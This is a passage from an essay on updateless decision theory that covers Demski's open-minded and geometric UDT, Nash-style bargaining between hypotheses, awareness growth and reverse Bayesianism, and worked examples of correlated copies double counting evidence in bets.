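Demski also argues for open-mindedness with a thought experiment about AI. Designers know exactly what people value and want a machine to act on people's own prior, but they can't tell which of two candidates is the right one. If the machine could find out, the designers would want it to do so and act on that prior, instead of acting forever on an even mixture of the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

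This is a good reason not to fix a prior too soon, but it doesn't settle which discoveries are about the prior. If a proof of Y1 is a discovery about the prior, a copy in Finnveden's example will bet as an updating agent would, just as it does when it defers to an ideal agent that knows all of mathematics. One commenter on the post would keep a fixed prior about physics and learn freely about logic, but Finnveden's example counts against that too.

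### Bargaining between hypotheses

Another way to limit the influence of the lizards is to treat the hypotheses in the prior as parties with their own interests. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* illustrates this with an agent that has $500 and will meet Omega five times over the same coin. Each payment of $100 after tails would have earned it $10,000 after heads. The agent maximises the product of what it ends up with in the two cases, which is how the economist John Nash proposed to divide the gains from a bargain:

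| Times the agent pays | Money after heads | Money after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. If it maximised expected money under its prior, it would pay all five times.

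Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a general rule. The fallback, if the hypotheses cannot agree, is the policy of an updating agent. The agent chooses the policy p that maximises

product over hypotheses h of (E_h[U | my policy is p] − E_h[U | fallback])

The chosen policy must do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis. It is also the best policy according to some prior, which Demski calls the "fair" prior, but this prior may differ from the agent's "honest" prior.

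In Demski's main example, an AI is equally unsure whether people value rainbows or puppies, and it can easily find out. Whichever they value, they want it even in the world where they would have valued the other. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. If people value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 100 in each of the two worlds, so its expected value is 0.5 × 200 = 100. Making whatever people turn out to value has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. A prior-based AI therefore makes rainbows even if it learns that people value puppies. Under Geometric UDT, the AI makes what people value, because always making rainbows scores worse under the puppy hypothesis. A commenter thinks rainbows are the right answer, given the assumptions. Demski replies that always making rainbows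 would be an avoidable disaster if people actually valued puppies.

Geometric UDT would protect an agent from Dutch books that it foresees, but not from accepting the squared odds. In Conitzer's coloured rooms, an updating Beauty loses 2 in all four worlds, while refusing every bet leaves her with 0 in all four. Refusing is better under every hypothesis, so she avoids the certain loss. In Christiano's calculator bet, the fallback is to accept, which wins the copies 0.99N if X is true and loses them 10N if it is false. Agreeing to refuse would be worse under the hypothesis that X is true, so the copies accept. Demski acknowledges a weakness of this kind. If two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, no policy is an improvement under both, and the product can never rise above zero.

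### How awareness is supposed to grow

Unlike geometric UDT, the 2023 proposal has to treat awareness growth as a special category. Finnveden finds the proposal hard to evaluate without knowing how awareness growth would work mechanically. An algorithm would have to detect when its awareness had grown and then calculate a new prior.

Macé and colleagues treat the method for setting the new prior as an input to their theory. One option they discuss is reverse Bayesianism, which preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. But this doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Alice could give crazy predictors 5% or 50%, and her choice depends on which probability she uses. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew observes that epistemologists have a well-developed account of learning from evidence but no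 satisfactory account of awareness growth. But in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism can treat awareness growth as a refinement of the possibilities an agent already has. On this view, Alice's original prior would have needed a vaguer category that included crazy predictors, such as "the predictor does something I haven't thought of".

It can also be hard to tell awareness growth from a logical update. Someone who first realises that the world might be a simulation becomes aware of a new possibility. If she then works out that a known argument makes this likely, she makes a logical update. A student who learns Newton's laws of motion probably does both. She may never have thought of the formula for force, but she may have imagined an object coasting through empty space and wrongly expected it to slow down. To follow the 2023 rule, she would have to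 let the formula change her prior but not let the correction about the coasting object change it.

### When a new idea reaches only some copies

New ideas do not occur to every copy, and whether one does may depend on whether it is true. Suppose a hypothesis H occurs to 80% of an agent's copies if it is true and to 20% if it is false, and all the copies who think of it can bet on it. Each of them decides H should have had a prior probability of 1/2. They then accept odds of up to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.2) = 4 to 1, which is the right limit ex ante. A copy that also treated having thought of H as evidence would give H a probability of 80% and accept odds of up to 16 to 1. The open-minded rule forbids this update, so it prevents double counting in this case.

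But the copy has to ignore whatever made it think of H. For example, Alice thinks of crazy predictors because a predictor has just dared when she expected it to swerve. She then has to estimate how common she should have thought such predictors were, and what she has just seen could easily influence her estimate.

A new idea can also change the probability of an old one. Let X be a claim with a prior probability of 1/2. Of 100 copies, half follow one line of thought about X and half follow another. If X is true, each line has an 80% chance of leading to a new, simple explanation of why X would be true. If X is false, the chance is 20%. The two lines are independent, and all 50 copies following a line find any explanation it leads to. The copies who find one decide that X should have had a prior probability of 80%, because a simple explanation makes a claim more plausible. They can all bet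 on X.

A copy that has found an explanation expects the other group to have found theirs with probability 80% if X is true and 20% if it is false. It therefore expects 50 + 40 = 90 bettors if X is true and 50 + 10 = 60 if it is false, so its limit is

(0.8 × 90) / (0.2 × 60) = 6 to 1

Before any copy starts to think, the expected number of bettors is 80 if X is true and 20 if it is false, so each copy can risk at most $4 to win $1 without the group expecting a loss. Suppose the copies are offered a bet that risks $5 to win $1. Each copy that has found an explanation expects the group to gain 0.8 × $90 − 0.2 × 60 × $5 = $12. But over many such claims, half of them true, the group loses an average of $10 per claim.

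A bookmaker could exploit the change. At the start, each copy would accept a bet that loses 1 if it finds an explanation and X is true, and wins 4.1 if it finds one and X is false. This bet has an expected value of 0.4 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4.1 = 0.01. After finding an explanation, the copy would also accept a bet that wins 0.9 if X is true and loses 5 if X is false, since these odds are below 6 to 1. A copy that finds an explanation therefore loses 0.1 in total if X is true and 0.9 if X is false, while a copy that finds none breaks even.

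Reverse Bayesianism would prevent this if the copies also left the question of which explanations exist to the prior. The copies knew about both X and its negation beforehand, so the odds between X and its negation would stay even, and 4 to 1 would again be the limit. But as Macé and colleagues report, Anna Mahtani and, separately, Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism cannot be a general rule, because becoming aware of a new possibility may be evidence about the old ones. If they are right, awareness growth can provide the same kind of evidence that an updating agent counts twice. A defender of the 2023 proposal might answer that judging X more plausible is a logical update and should not change the prior. That answer would make it even more important for the proposal to distinguish clearly between logical updates and awareness growth.

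### Beliefs that all correlated agents share

The other suggestion, made in reply to Finnveden, is that an agent can safely learn whatever it needs in order to follow EDT at all, because every copy correlated with it must believe the same things. This doesn't depend on whether the belief is new.

The participant who proposed this thinks many basic questions about how limited minds reason are still open. They find it plausible that causality will turn out to be a necessary ingredient, but expect it to be only a convenient way of describing which things are independent of each other.

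Finnveden finds the argument plausible but not very robust, and considers it a bold assumption that all correlated EDT agents would start with the same core of beliefs.

Even if they did, the core would settle very little. An agent can reason about bets without an opinion on Y1, X or the digits of π, so none of these belongs in the core. A larger core would settle more questions, but correlated agents would be less likely to share all of it.

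### Priors built from different sentences

Finnveden's example of agents with different cores comes from Christiano's report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*. *New report* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the report's algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences and updating them on observations. The algorithm relaxes the requirement of logical consistency so that a limited reasoner can meet it.

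Christiano's agent starts with a set of sentences, S₀. It chooses probabilities that are logically coherent on that set and on certain extensions of it, and that otherwise have maximum entropy, meaning they are spread as evenly as the constraints allow. The whole prior is therefore in place at the beginning. By contrast, the prices of the logical inductors in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) improve as the algorithm runs. Christiano's agent updates on its observations and so double counts them in the usual way. Finnveden considers a version that scores its responses by the prior instead.

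The choice of S₀ matters, as a simplified case shows. If S₀ contains a statement Y and nothing connected with it, maximum entropy gives Y a probability of 1/2. Now suppose that S₀ also contains a statement A and the known truth "A or Y". Then either both A and Y are true, only A is, or only Y is. Maximum entropy gives each of these three cases a probability of 1/3, so Y now has probability 2/3.

Suppose there are 100 agents. Half of them check whether they can include "A or Y", and the other half check "B or Y", where B is unrelated to A and also true half the time. Those whose statement is true build their priors from it, and all of them can then bet on Y. If Y is true, both "or" statements are true and all 100 agents bet. If Y is false, each statement is true only half the time. An agent that has used "A or Y" therefore expects 50 + 25 = 75 bettors in that case, and its limit is

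(2/3 × 100) / (1/3 × 75) ≈ 2.67 to 1

Over many statements like Y, an average of 50 agents bet when the statement is false, so they break even at odds of 2 to 1. At $2.50 to $1, they gain $100 on each true statement and lose an average of $125 on each false one. They count the logical evidence twice, although none has changed its mind.

This is the double counting that Finnveden considers a bad sign even though no bookmaker can exploit it. DiGiovanni could reply that these agents have no earlier standpoint of their own to be inconsistent with. But the agents care about their total winnings and lose money over many statements, so the complaint is the same as in the calculator bet.

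The example would fail if differences in S₀ made the agents reason so differently that their choices were no longer correlated. Finnveden thinks the choice of S₀ is arbitrary enough that it could differ between agents that still choose alike. Christiano's report assumes a reasonably sized set of sentences of interest, including possible observations, decisions, values and explanations. A defender of the shared core would remove every sentence that an EDT agent could do without. That would rule out "A or Y", but also leave the agent with no reason to give Y any probability other than 1/2.

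A bookmaker could exploit the agents if they kept refining their priors after they started to bet, as Finnveden expects realistic agents to do. If an agent started with "A or Y" and later added B and "B or Y", five combinations of truth values would remain possible, and Y would be true in four of them. The agent's probability for Y would rise from 2/3 to 4/5, and a bookmaker who had already taken its bets at the old odds could offer it new bets at the new odds.
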